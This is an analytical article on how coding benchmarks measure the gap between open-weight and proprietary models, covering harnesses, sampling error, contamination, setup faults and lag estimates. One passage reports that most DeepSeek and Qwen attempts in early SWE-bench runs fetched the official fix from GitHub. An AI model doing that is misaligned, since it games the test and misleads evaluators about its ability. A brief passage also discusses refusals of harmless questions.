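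The names can also be misleading. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 552B parameters and replaced the company's previous flagship, even though "Flash" usually means a small, cheap version of a model. GLM-5.3-Flash is closer to the usual meaning, since it uses only 18B of its 320B parameters at a time. The table lists Kimi K3 instead of the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it leaves out the leading open-weight model of December 2026.

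The two versions of the split give very different results for GLM-5.3-Flash. It trails Astra by 35.8 points after repair, and execution accounts for 10.9 of those points using GLM's mean score or 27.6 using Astra's. Because 70% of GLM's programs still crash, nobody can say how good they would have been if they had run.

### A low execution rate on one task

Claude Fable 5.1's programs ran 18% of the time on the first ExeWorldBench task, which shows a picture of a single mechanism, and 91% of the time on the task with several stages, which is supposed to be harder. Difficulty alone therefore can't explain the low figure. After repair, all the programs for the first task ran, which suggests that the model kept making the same technical mistake, perhaps using one outdated command.

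Fixing crashes also changed Fable's rank. On the written specifications, Fable beat Astra by 10 points on first attempts because more of its programs ran, but it lost by 10 points after repair. The first-attempt ranking suits someone who will run the code once and give up if it crashes, while the ranking after repair suits someone who can get errors fixed.

### The repairer and the judge

GPT-6 Astra, a proprietary model, did all the repairs, so Kimi K3's repaired scores reflect both models' work rather than what a user would get from Kimi K3 alone. If Astra improved some scenes while fixing them, the weaker models would probably have gained most, and the true quality gap would be wider than the measured one. Astra could also have been better at preserving programs written in its own style, which would make the true gap narrower. Having each model repair its own errors would be a more useful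 test for anyone choosing between them.

Astra also wrote the specifications, which might suit the way it approaches a problem. Claude Opus 5 and human reviewers then checked them.

The judge, Claude Opus 5.5, had no obvious family reason to prefer Astra to Kimi K3, and it ranked Astra above Fable, a model from its own family. A bigger concern is that it scored animations from a sample of frames. *WorldBench* (2026), which tests models on writing 3D worlds for a web browser, found that reading the code and observing the running world gave different results on 32% of the required items for five frontier models. Code can define an object that never becomes visible, and an object can look right in a picture without working as intended. Reading the code alone is no safer. An early version of *WorldBench* searched the code for keywords, and a one-line file of variable names scored as highly as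 any actual 3D world.

The percentages also make the programs look more successful than they were. In the example specification with the two crossing objects, seven of the 23 conditions describe the starting position, so a program could meet 30% of the conditions by putting everything in the right place and then doing nothing. Peng and colleagues found that models called through an API were generally better at the starting conditions than at the later ones. Kimi's 22% therefore doesn't mean that a fifth of its machines worked. On the separate score for causal steps, Kimi's programs that ran averaged 0.78 out of 10, and Astra's averaged 2.78.

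### What a harness changes

Outside benchmarks, programmers whose code crashes usually paste the error back into the chat and ask again. A harness automates this loop, repeating it until the model marks the work as finished or reaches a limit on time, steps or tokens. *3DCodeBench* (2026) criticises earlier tests of 3D modelling for leaving out this refinement, which real design work depends on.

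Two systems in ExeWorldBench had a harness, and their code almost always ran. GPT-6 Astra in Codex CLI had an execution rate of 99% or 100% on each of the four tasks, and Claude Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's Claude Code reached 100% on all of them.

| Conditions met on written specifications | First attempt | After repair | In its maker's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.2% | 41.1% | 90.1% |
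| Claude Fable 5.1 | 28.8% | 31.3% | 75.2% |

Astra scored 49 points higher with the harness than with the repaired programs, mostly because it built better machines. The higher execution rate accounts for only 4 to 8 of those points. The machines were likely better because a model with a harness can run the simulation, find that the ball misses the ramp, and move the ramp.

Peng and colleagues did not run any open-weight model this way. Comparing Astra's 90% in Codex CLI with Kimi K3's 18% after repair would therefore give a gap of 72 points, more than two thirds of which comes from giving only Astra a harness. Kimi K3 might have gained just as much from one, or it might have been unable to use the feedback.

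### Open-weight and proprietary models in the same harness

Other 2026 tests did give both kinds of model the same harness. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three harnesses: Claude Code, OpenCode and the very simple mini-SWE-agent. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from open-source projects. The model edits the project's code, and hidden tests check the fix. Liu and Han cut off internet access because in early runs 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts had fetched the official fix from GitHub.

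The table lists four of the models and how many of the 45 hardest tasks each one solved. A range shows the results of repeated runs. Two of the Qwen runs lost a task or two to technical faults.

| Model | Access | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | proprietary | 36–37 | 37 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | open weights | 23–24 | 20–21 | 27 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | open weights | 19–22 | 18–20 | 18 |
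| Qwen3.8-27B | open weights | 19–20 | 17–18 | 14–17 |

Claude Opus 5.5 leads by at least 11 tasks in every harness, so the gap remains even when the models share one. On the larger and easier remainder of the benchmark, Claude's lead over DeepSeek shrinks to roughly 10 points, with pass rates of 93% to 95% against 81% to 84%.

Changing the harness mattered less than changing the model. When Liu and Han repeated a run on the hard tasks with nothing altered, the outcome typically changed on 13% of them. Switching the harness also changed the outcome on 13%, and switching the model changed it on 26%. A few pairings of harness and model were exceptions. OpenCode did 14 points better than mini-SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, but 9 points worse with Qwen3.8-27B on the easier ones. Part of the Qwen deficit probably comes from replies that hit a length limit. Claude Code prompted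 the model to continue, but OpenCode did not, and 33 of the 34 attempts that ended at the limit failed.

*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports a case where the gap doubled when the harnesses changed. It covers 82 difficult tasks from 29 benchmarks, many of them outside programming. In Terminus-2, a plain shared harness, GPT-5.5 passed 19.5% of the tasks and the best open-weight model, GLM 5.2, passed 9.8%. In a second round, GPT-5.5 used OpenAI's own Codex and rose to 28.0%, while GLM 5.2 used Claude Code and fell to 8.5%, a drop of one task. The second round was hardly neutral, because the open-weight models had to work in a competitor's product.

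Attempts that run out of time also earn nothing, so the same split applies to them. In *Harbor-Index*, the three leading models, all proprietary, timed out on 18.7% of attempts, while the other six, five of them open-weight, timed out on 36.7%. Average pass rates over both harnesses were about 18% for the leading three and 5.5% for the other six. Timeouts explain between 1.6 and 4 points of this gap of nearly 13 points, and most of the rest comes from attempts that finished with a wrong answer.

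The share of failures due to wrong results depends partly on the harness, even when the pass rate hardly changes. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) gave Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 the same 50 command-line tasks in three harnesses. Each model's pass rate varied by at most 8 points across harnesses, but the failures differed. With Goose, a stuck model tended to stop without committing to an answer. With OpenHands, it more often submitted a plausible but wrong solution or used up its allowed turns. OpenCode runs more often ran out of time.

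*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tests recent models, but its tasks are everyday errands such as checking a bill, so it provides limited evidence about programming. GPT-6 Astra beat Kimi K3.1 Pro in all five harnesses. Its lead was 35 points in Codex but 16 in Claude Code, where Astra did worst and Kimi did best. Testing in only one harness would have made the gap seem more exact than it is.

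*ShellBench* also shows that a strict pass rule can fail many attempts that reach the right answer. One task was to find a restaurant that suited everyone's budget, diet and travel time, and to name the files that supported the choice. Of 846 attempts, 828 picked the right restaurant, but only 220 passed. Another 518 failed solely because they didn't name all the required files.

Using a common harness does not necessarily lower models' scores. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that one harness, with small adjustments for each model family, matched or exceeded the published scores for 61 of 66 combinations of model and benchmark. But an unsuitable harness can lower scores. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026), a test on electrical engineering, ran three open-weight models and the proprietary Claude Haiku 4.5 in both OpenCode and Aider. The tasks required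 written answers, and every model did worse in Aider, which is a tool for editing code.

| Model | Access | OpenCode | Aider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | proprietary | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Kimi K2.5 | open weights | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| GLM-4.6 | open weights | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | open weights | 0.66 | 0.53 |

Kimi K2.5 beat Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, in both OpenCode and Aider. GLM-4.6 beat Haiku in OpenCode but lost to it in Aider, and Qwen3-Coder-Next did the reverse. The mistakes in this benchmark included a fault current a thousand times too small, which an engineer could easily miss if the program ran without an error.

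## Checking that a measured gap is real

A gap between two models can come from chance in which questions the test includes, from test answers in one model's training data, or from a mistake in running one of the models. Chance is the easiest to check because the calculation requires only the two scores and the number of questions.

### Sampling error

InfiBench's 234 questions are a small sample of the questions that programmers ask. Another 234 of the same kind would have given every model a slightly different score, and the standard error estimates how different. For a model that earns a share *p* of the points on *n* questions, the usual formula is:

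*SE* = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

GPT-4's score of 70.6% has a standard error of √(0.706 × 0.294/234), or about 3 points. A range of two standard errors either side of the measured score covers a model's true score about 95% of the time, so GPT-4's true score is probably between 65% and 76%. The standard error of the gap between two models is √(*SE*ᴬ² + *SE*ᴮ²).

| InfiBench comparison | Gap | Standard error of the gap | 95% range |
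|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B over Llama 2 7B | 3.2 | 4.5 | −5.6 to 11.9 |
| GPT-4 over Llama 2 70B | 31.3 | 4.4 | 22.8 to 39.9 |
| GPT-4 over Llama 2 7B | 34.5 | 4.3 | 26.0 to 43.0 |
| GPT-4 over DeepSeek Coder V2 | 5.1 | 4.3 | −3.3 to 13.6 |

The first range includes zero, so we can't tell from these scores which Llama 2 model is better. GPT-4 is clearly ahead of both but, by this method, not clearly ahead of DeepSeek Coder V2.

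InfiBench reports a score of 70.64% ± 0.82% for GPT-4, a margin that Li and colleagues got by running the model three times on the same questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the noise in a model's answers from the noise in the choice of questions. Repeat runs measure only the first kind, so InfiBench's margins make its scores look much more precise than they are. Llama 2 70B has no margin because Li and colleagues ran models above 30B parameters only once.

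Comparing the models question by question gives a more precise answer. If two models tend to struggle with the same questions, an unusually hard set lowers both scores and has less effect on the gap. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula, where *r* is the correlation between the two models' scores on individual questions:

*SE* of the gap = √(*SE*ᴬ² + *SE*ᴮ² − 2 × *r* × *SE*ᴬ × *SE*ᴮ)

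With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the Llama 2 gap falls from 4.5 points to 3.2, which is still as large as the gap. The correlation would have to reach about 0.87 for the 70B model to be clearly better. A correlation of about 0.63 would be enough to show a clear gap between GPT-4 and DeepSeek Coder V2. Li and colleagues published the raw answers, so anyone could measure the correlation by regrading them.

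Averaging several answers to each question also makes smaller gaps detectable. In Wang's example, two models each solve about half of HumanEval's 164 problems. With one answer per problem and no pairing, they must differ by 11 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Pairing cuts this to 8 points, and pairing plus averaging cuts it to between 2 and 4. The smallest Phi-3 model trailed GPT-3.5 by less than 4 points on HumanEval, so that gap could easily be luck.

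Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make answers vary less, because this can increase the variance between questions. In one of his examples, a model's chances of getting true-or-false questions right are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, each chance becomes 0 or 1, which triples the variance between questions.

The simple formula is only a rough guide for InfiBench because it is meant for answers marked right or wrong. InfiBench gives partial credit, which usually makes scores vary less. If every answer earned exactly 70% credit, the true standard error would be zero, but the formula would still give 3 points. The 3-point estimate of GPT-4's standard error is therefore probably a little too high.

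Treating related questions as independent makes a gap look more certain than it is. On a set of 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, Miller found that the standard error rose from 0.86 points to 1.62 once he treated the translations of a problem as related. The same applies to Zhang and Kothari's LeetCode test, which used 944 problems in five programming languages. DeepSeek-R1's lead of 2.6 points over GPT-4.1 looks secure if we count 4,720 separate questions, which gives a standard error of 0.7. If a model's results on a problem were the same in every language, there would be only 944 separate questions and the standard error would be 1.6, which would leave the lead in doubt. The true standard error is between these two values.

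Published standard errors may often be too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical test pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

Scores for a single type of question are even less certain. On InfiBench, DeepSeek Coder V2 trailed GPT-4 by 7 points on fixing configurations, but the benchmark has only about 37 such questions, so the gap amounts to fewer than three questions.

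### Contamination

A gap too large to be chance may still not reflect ability if one model saw the answers in training. InfiBench's questions come from public Stack Overflow posts, and Li and colleagues note that models such as DeepSeek Coder and StarCoder 2 may have trained on them. The usual signs of such contamination are a score that drops when somebody rewords the questions, or one that is much higher on old questions than on new ones.

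Testers have three common ways to deal with questions that may have been in a model's training data, all imperfect. They can reword the questions so that word-for-word memory doesn't help, but a model that has learned the solution can still use it. They can use questions written after the model's training data ended, but these are new only until the next model comes out, and they may also be harder for another reason, such as covering newer software. They can also keep the questions private and off the web, but testing a proprietary model means sending the questions to its maker's servers, while a tester can run an open-weight model without showing them to anyone.

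InfiBench relies on rewording questions to limit contamination. To test whether this worked, Li and colleagues graded the original human answers as if a model had copied them. The best of up to ten answers per question earned 65.2%, less than GPT-4 scored. They concluded that contamination had little effect, but the breakdown by grading method makes that conclusion hard to accept.

| Grading method | Best of ten human answers | GPT-4 |
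|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 83.3% | 66.6% |
| Unit tests | 7.0% | 76.0% |
| Blank filling | 30.4% | 58.1% |
| Text similarity | 79.9% | 84.3% |

Copying the forum answer did badly on unit tests and blank filling, because a forum post is in the wrong format for them. On keyword questions, which make up more than half of the benchmark, it beat GPT-4 by 17 points. A model that remembered the post could do better than copying by turning the post into a function or using it to fill in the blanks. Copying's 65.2% is also higher than the score of every open-weight model in the study except DeepSeek Coder V2, so memorised answers could have raised almost any of their scores.

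Li and colleagues also point out that models trained on Stack Overflow data had no significant advantage over the others. This is better evidence, but the models differ in many other ways that could hide an advantage. When the researchers trained Code Llama 13B on Stack Overflow data with the test questions removed, its score rose by 14 points, and Mixtral's rose by 7. The data evidently helps a lot even without the test questions, so it is odd that no advantage showed up across models. The effect of contamination on InfiBench is unknown, and there isn't much reason to assume it is small.

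Li and colleagues published the identifiers of the source posts, so a developer could train the same model with and without those posts and measure how much they add. Li and colleagues also suggest a warning sign: a model reaches the level of the human answers, between 50% and 65%, and then stops improving with size. Several large open-weight models were in that range in 2024, but so were GPT-3.5 and all three of Anthropic's Claude 3 models, so the sign is weak on its own.

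### Public and private tests

If contamination raises the scores of open-weight models more than those of proprietary ones, the gap should be wider on private tests. *How far behind are open models?*, published on the forum LessWrong in 2026, found this pattern. Open-weight models were roughly 8 to 10 months behind the best proprietary ones on eight private benchmarks, compared with 4 to 6 months on nine public benchmarks.

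The researchers set score thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five points, and counted the months between the first closed model to reach each threshold and the first open one. They rejected a threshold if some untested model would probably have changed the result. Claude Opus 4.7 made these judgements, and the researchers sometimes overruled it, always to keep a data point it had rejected. About 110 data points remained.

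The 110 gap measurements are not independent. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, reached several thresholds that OpenAI's o1-preview had been first to reach, and each counts as a separate gap of about 4.3 months. Few of the 17 benchmarks test programming. The clearest cases are the public benchmarks Aider Polyglot and Terminal-Bench and the private benchmark WeirdML, which tests machine-learning code.

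In the comments, readers objected to some of the data. One asked how Kimi K2.5 could be ten months behind at one point on ARC-AGI-2, a private test of abstract puzzles, when the closed models that outscored it were released less than ten months before it. The researchers replied that the method records every gap a model closes at that model's release date, including gaps at lower scores that closed models had passed long before. Kimi K2.5 was therefore less than ten months behind the frontier overall.

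The same reader complained that some private tests had not covered recent open models, an omission that can matter when so few models are tested. He suggested using a result for DeepSeek V4 Pro from CAISI, a US government testing centre. The researchers were reluctant because CAISI had run the test differently and had scored Claude Opus 4.6 at 63%, compared with an official figure of about 69%. They agreed, though, that an official result for DeepSeek V4 Pro could add gaps as short as five months.

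The researchers' explanation is that developers of open models leave test questions in the training data, train towards public tests, or both. Training towards a test doesn't require leaked questions. *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) describes a market in training environments, which are practice tasks that software can mark automatically. A company can buy or build one that closely resembles a public benchmark. Rewording the benchmark's questions would not reveal this kind of training, because the model has learned the type of task rather than the answers. Lambert presumes that the leading Chinese laboratories focus slightly more on benchmarks than their American rivals. He also thinks the Chinese models are strong, and rejects the idea that overfitting alone explains their reputation.

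Private tests may instead measure different skills. All three benchmarks that the LessWrong analysis classes as reasoning are private, so the analysis can't separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of the subject. Lambert says open models are very far behind on WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2, and describes both as unlike the tasks that models usually train on. If that difference explains the larger gap on private tests, programmers would notice a gap that size on unusual problems and one closer to the public-test gap on routine questions.

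Some of the difference may also come from flaws in the private tests. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark, and has access to most of its problems. ARC's questions have passed through commercial APIs. Testers who want to protect their questions also tend to run Chinese open models through other hosting companies, some of which run them badly. All of these flaws would make the gap on private tests look too large. On the public tests, developers reported many of the scores themselves, including every open-model result that counts for Humanity's Last Exam, one of the nine benchmarks.

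A fairer experiment would use new private questions of the same type as those in a public test and run both sets on the same machines. If the gap were wider on the private set, leaked questions would be the likely cause. If it stayed the same, differences in skill or in training for that type of task would be more plausible. Until someone does this, the private figure is the safer guide to how well an open model will perform on unfamiliar work, but leaked questions may not explain all of the difference between the private and public figures.

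### Faults in the set-up

Companies that make proprietary models usually run them on systems they have tested themselves. The tester or a hosting company has to set up an open-weight model correctly, and a mistake in the setup can look like a weakness of the model.

| Fault | How it shows | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong chat template | stray markers in the text, or a model that replies to itself | rerun with the maker's template |
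| Output limit too low | answers that are empty or stop mid-sentence | raise the limit and compare |
| Wrong sampling settings | scores well below the maker's own | use the recommended settings |
| Fault at the hosting company | different scores from different hosts | compare with a copy run from the official weights |
| Compressed weights | lower scores, or different kinds of failure | rerun some questions at full precision |
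| Refusals | apologies in reply to harmless questions | read a sample of the answers |

A chat template is the exact layout of labels and separators that a chat model needs in its input. A wrong template probably explains why Code Llama 70B apologised in reply to harmless InfiBench questions. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, the 70B model needs a different template from the smaller versions. The 70B template starts each message with a label for its source, puts a special separator between messages, and ends the prompt with an empty message from the assistant to the user.

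The stray markers in its InfiBench answers are these same labels, and its scores also fit this explanation. Chat training raised the 70B model's HumanEval score from 53.0% to 67.8%, but on the InfiBench questions with unit tests, the chat version scored 32.0%, compared with 45.0% for the base version. Both tests run the model's code, so chat training probably did not make the model worse at programming.

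A genuine refusal usually replaces the answer and still occurs when the template is correct. It should count against a model, since the user gets no help. Best@10 hides most refusals because a model can refuse nine of its ten attempts and still get full marks.

Template faults also affect newer models. vLLM is a popular program for running open-weight models, and its guide *Chasing 100% Accuracy* tells users to choose copies of Kimi K2 with corrected chat templates. Two testers who downloaded the model at different times could therefore have got different results.

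### Output limits and hosting companies

Li and colleagues limited models of up to 30B parameters to 1,024 tokens per answer. This was reasonable in 2024, when GPT-4's longest answer on the benchmark had 662 tokens. The same limit would ruin the score of a model that reasons at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, needs a limit above 32,000 tokens to run GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, properly. Some hosting companies set lower limits.

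Epoch AI ran several open-weight models through different hosts and found that every model's score varied by host. Some hosts cut answers off before the stated limit or returned nothing. Others rejected requests that arrived too quickly, which Epoch AI counted as wrong answers. One host did not receive the correct reasoning-effort setting for GPT-OSS, so all three effort levels scored the same. Hosts did noticeably worse with the newer GLM-4.6 than with older models such as Qwen3. A test run in the week of a model's release is therefore more likely to understate its ability than one run a few months later.

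Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, measured these differences against reference copies that it ran itself from the official weights. On hard science and other academic questions, GLM-5.2 scored half the reference or less on the hosts with the tightest output limits. On tool calling, GPT-OSS-120B scored 22% on some hosts and 37% on the reference copy. Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference. The lowest-scoring hosts of GLM-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B produced about half as many tokens as the reference, so comparing token counts is a quick way to spot a problem.

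Neither organisation compared hosts on writing code, so it is uncertain how much the host affects programming scores. Tool calling is probably the closest substitute, because a model working in a harness has to call tools to run its code.

Users can make similar mistakes themselves. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* traces a significant share of the odd scores that people reported for the company's models to wrong sampling settings. Moonshot responded by fixing the temperature at 1.0 in its own API when the model reasons before answering. InfiBench ran every model at 0.2, which would be wrong for such a model. Moonshot also found widespread differences between other companies' APIs and its own, and released tests for detecting them. It has a commercial interest in making its rivals' hosting look unreliable, but Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis found the same problem.

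### Compressed weights

People who run a model on their own hardware often quantize it, which means compressing it, typically to about four bits per parameter. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of two quantization methods, AWQ and GPTQ, on four code models. Each model wrote Python programs for 115 competition problems and could run its code up to five times per problem. The researchers repeated everything three times.

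| Problems solved | Uncompressed | AWQ | GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 7.8% | 7.3% | 6.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 11.3% | 9.3% | 9.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 13.9% | 10.7% | 11.0% |
| Devstral Small 24B | 4.6% | 6.1% | 5.5% |

None of the losses is statistically significant, and Mehboob and colleagues conclude that four-bit compression appears practical. But a test with so few solved problems could easily miss a real loss. All three Qwen models did worse under both methods, and the 32B model solved more than a fifth fewer problems. Comparing a compressed 32B model with a proprietary one may overstate the gap by a few points.

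Compression also changed how the models worked. Over the three runs, the uncompressed 7B model solved 17 problems without running its code and 10 after running it. With AWQ, it solved none without running its code and 25 after. The total only fell from 27 to 25, but someone using the AWQ version in an ordinary chat, where it couldn't run code, might have noticed a large difference. After compression, Devstral's programs crashed less often but gave wrong answers or ran out of time more often, so its execution rate could improve without a clear improvement in the number of problems solved.

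The compression method also matters. *Quantize with Confidence?* (Afrin, Haque and Mastropaolo, 2026) compares six four-bit methods on the 7B versions of Qwen2.5-Coder and Code Llama. AQLM matched or beat the uncompressed models, while QuIP# lost the most, especially on complex prompts. One of the Python test sets has only 42 tasks, so a single task changes the score by more than two percentage points and small differences there mean little. The paper also cites earlier studies in which compression to two or three bits notably reduced performance, and in which four-bit models lost more in less common programming languages such as Lua.

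These experiments cover models with at most 32B parameters, and their results may not carry over to the largest open-weight models, some of which are released with most of their parameters in four bits. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* lists Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B with official weights partly in a four-bit format. A four-bit copy of one of these models may be exactly what the maker released, so a tester has to check whether a host has compressed it further.

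## How many months open-weight models are behind

A lag is the time open-weight models take to match a proprietary model's score. It depends only on the release dates and the order of the scores, so unlike a gap in points, it stays the same if the test scores are rescaled.

On InfiBench's technical questions, for example, DeepSeek Coder V2 scored 65.5%. It came out on 17 June 2024, by Epoch AI's dates. The earliest GPT-4 version tested, from 13 June 2023, scored higher, which puts the lag at 370 days. Li and colleagues didn't test the original GPT-4 from March 2023, and leaving out an early proprietary model can shorten the measured lag but not lengthen it. If the original would have scored as well as the June version, the true lag was 15 months.

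Luck can make open-weight models look further behind than they are. *How far behind are open models?* points out that the first model to pass a given score often does so partly by chance. Testers usually run more proprietary models than open-weight ones, so proprietary models get more chances to pass a score early by luck.

### Raschka's count in December 2026

Raschka calculated lags in general ability using scores from the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes as an estimate of general capability across the company's tests. The company also publishes an Intelligence Index, but the tests in that index change between versions, so it is less suitable for comparing models from different years.

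| Open-weight model | Lag when the weights came out | Release date of the matching proprietary model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days | 13 May 2024 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days | 12 September 2024 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days | about late April 2026 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days | 1 September 2026 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 days | 9 June 2026 |

The last column comes from counting back from each release. For Kimi K3, the count starts from the end of July, when Moonshot said it would publish the weights. The first two dates are those of GPT-4o and o1-preview. Raschka names Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 as the models that Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo matched.

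### Lag at release and lag today

Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on the Progress Index, a level that Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and 93 days on 3 December. When measured to the current date, the lag grows by one day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, even though Kimi's performance hasn't declined.

Lag is smallest when measured at release, because it grows each day until the next open-weight leader arrives. Suppose a new leader arrived every 90 days and was always 64 days behind at launch. The lag would grow from 64 to 154 days between releases, so the daily average would be 109 days.

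Neither kind of lag measures the gap in points. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points, 31 more than Kimi K3.1 Pro. Fable 5.2 had come out five days after Kimi's weights. If Fable 5.1 was the best proprietary model until then and scored close to 337, the gap grew from almost nothing to 31 points in those five days, while the lag grew only from 64 days to 69.

A lag measures how long ago proprietary models first reached the level that open-weight models have now reached. Someone planning ahead may instead want to know when an open-weight model will match Fable 5.2, which nobody can measure until it happens. A repeat of Kimi's 64-day lag would put the date at 12 January 2027, and a repeat of Ergo's 175-day lag would put it at 3 May 2027. Each date is extrapolated from a single model, so neither should carry much weight.

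### How Epoch AI puts different tests on one scale

A comparison over several years needs a scale that outlasts any single test. The Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model *m* a capability *C* and each test *b* a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the core of the method is a logistic curve:

*predicted score* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*ᵦ(*C*ₘ − *D*ᵦ)))

A computer then looks for the values that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones. Two models that never took the same test can still share a scale if other models took both of their tests. Epoch AI sets the units so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

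On a hypothetical test with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model at 150 on the index would score 50% and a model at 158 would score 83%. On an easier test with a difficulty of 110 and the same slope, both would score more than 99.9%. The same 8-point gap on the index can therefore mean a difference of 33 percentage points on one test and less than 0.1 on another.

The index measures general ability, and Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very good in its field. This could easily affect models trained mainly on code. A model also needs results on at least four tests before it gets a score, which leaves some new open-weight models out for a while.

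### Three months, four months or six

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023 (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3), with an average gap of 7 points. Its figures for early 2026 were slightly higher, at four months and 8 points (7 to 11).

The increase from three months to four is weak evidence that open-weight models are falling further behind, because the earlier estimate's interval already includes four months and the two estimates used different methods. The first compared the dates when open-weight and proprietary models reached the same scores. The second started with the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and counted back to the last day when the leading proprietary model was not significantly better than it.

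The "not significantly better" rule makes a big difference to the estimated gap because it can count near misses as matches. To allow for noise, Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the test results. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the proprietary one in at least 5% of these recalculations. One near miss is Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6, about two points below Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 and GPT-5.2 from December.

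When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the lag rose from four months to six. Raschka's rule is similarly strict, so the six-month figure is the better comparison for his results.

Converting the points into time also supports the longer figure. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points take 8/14 of a year, or almost seven months.

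### Measuring each era with its own tests

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) take a different approach in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, published in August by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI. They argue that using the same set of tests for all years is a mistake. People design a test to separate the models of their own time, but developers then improve their models on it until the top scores bunch together and the test stops being useful.

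Today's tests are too hard to rank old models reliably. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated lags from a version of the Intelligence Index built on hard recent tests. Models from 2023 score so low on it that their order is noisy. The index ranked Solar Mini, a small model, above stronger ones such as Llama 2 70B, and yaroslavvb had to remove Solar Mini by hand.

Cloutier and colleagues therefore split the history into three eras and chose separate tests for each. They scaled the scores on each test so that the best was 100, averaged them, and measured how long open-weight models took to match each era's first proprietary model.

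| Era | Tests include | Proprietary model | Open-weight model that matched it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | school mathematics, short Python problems, factual recall | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | 17 to 20 months |
| Reasoning | competition mathematics, very hard academic questions | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 8.5 months |
| Agentic | software engineering, command-line work, web research, banking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months |

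The first lag depends on whether we count from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 or of the GPT-3.5 Turbo API in March 2023. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the lag halves with every era.

Three eras are a small sample, and the result for the last one depends on which model marks its start. GPT-5.2 did better than Opus 4.5 on the agentic tests, but Cloutier and colleagues consider Opus 4.5 the real start of the era because it was more reliable in use. GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2. If the era starts with GPT-5.2, the catch-up time fell by about 30% between the last two eras instead of halving.

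The choice of tests affects the estimated lag just as much. According to Raschka, DeepSeek-R1 already matched a model from September 2024 when it came out in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. On the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose, the January version was still 12 points behind the September model, and only the May version closed the gap, a lag of 8.5 months.

The objection to a fixed set of tests is sound, but it applies less to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which can add new tests as old ones stop being useful. However, the index relies on the assumption that one number can describe both a model that answers exam questions and a model that spends hours repairing software. Analyzing eras separately avoids this assumption but can't produce one continuous trend.

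### Six lags for GLM-5.2

Several groups tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, which makes it a useful check on how much the method matters. Two of them are government bodies. CAISI is the American testing centre, and AISI is Britain's AI Security Institute, which reported its results in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| Comparison | Proprietary model at a similar level | Lag |
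|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Short cybersecurity tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Cybersecurity (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 4 months |
| Agentic tests (Cloutier and colleagues) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Overall ability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | about 6 months |
| Long simulated cyberattacks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

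The two CAISI lags are the differences between the release dates of the models CAISI names. The longest lag in the table is twice the shortest, even though both are for the same model, so a single figure such as "four months behind" is unlikely to be accurate to within a month.

### Which figures concern programming

Raschka's lags and Epoch AI's averages describe general ability, including mathematics, science and other subjects as well as programming. The agentic tests that Cloutier and colleagues used are closer to programming, since one covers software engineering and another command-line work. The InfiBench lag of a year or more is specific to technical questions, but it dates from 2024.

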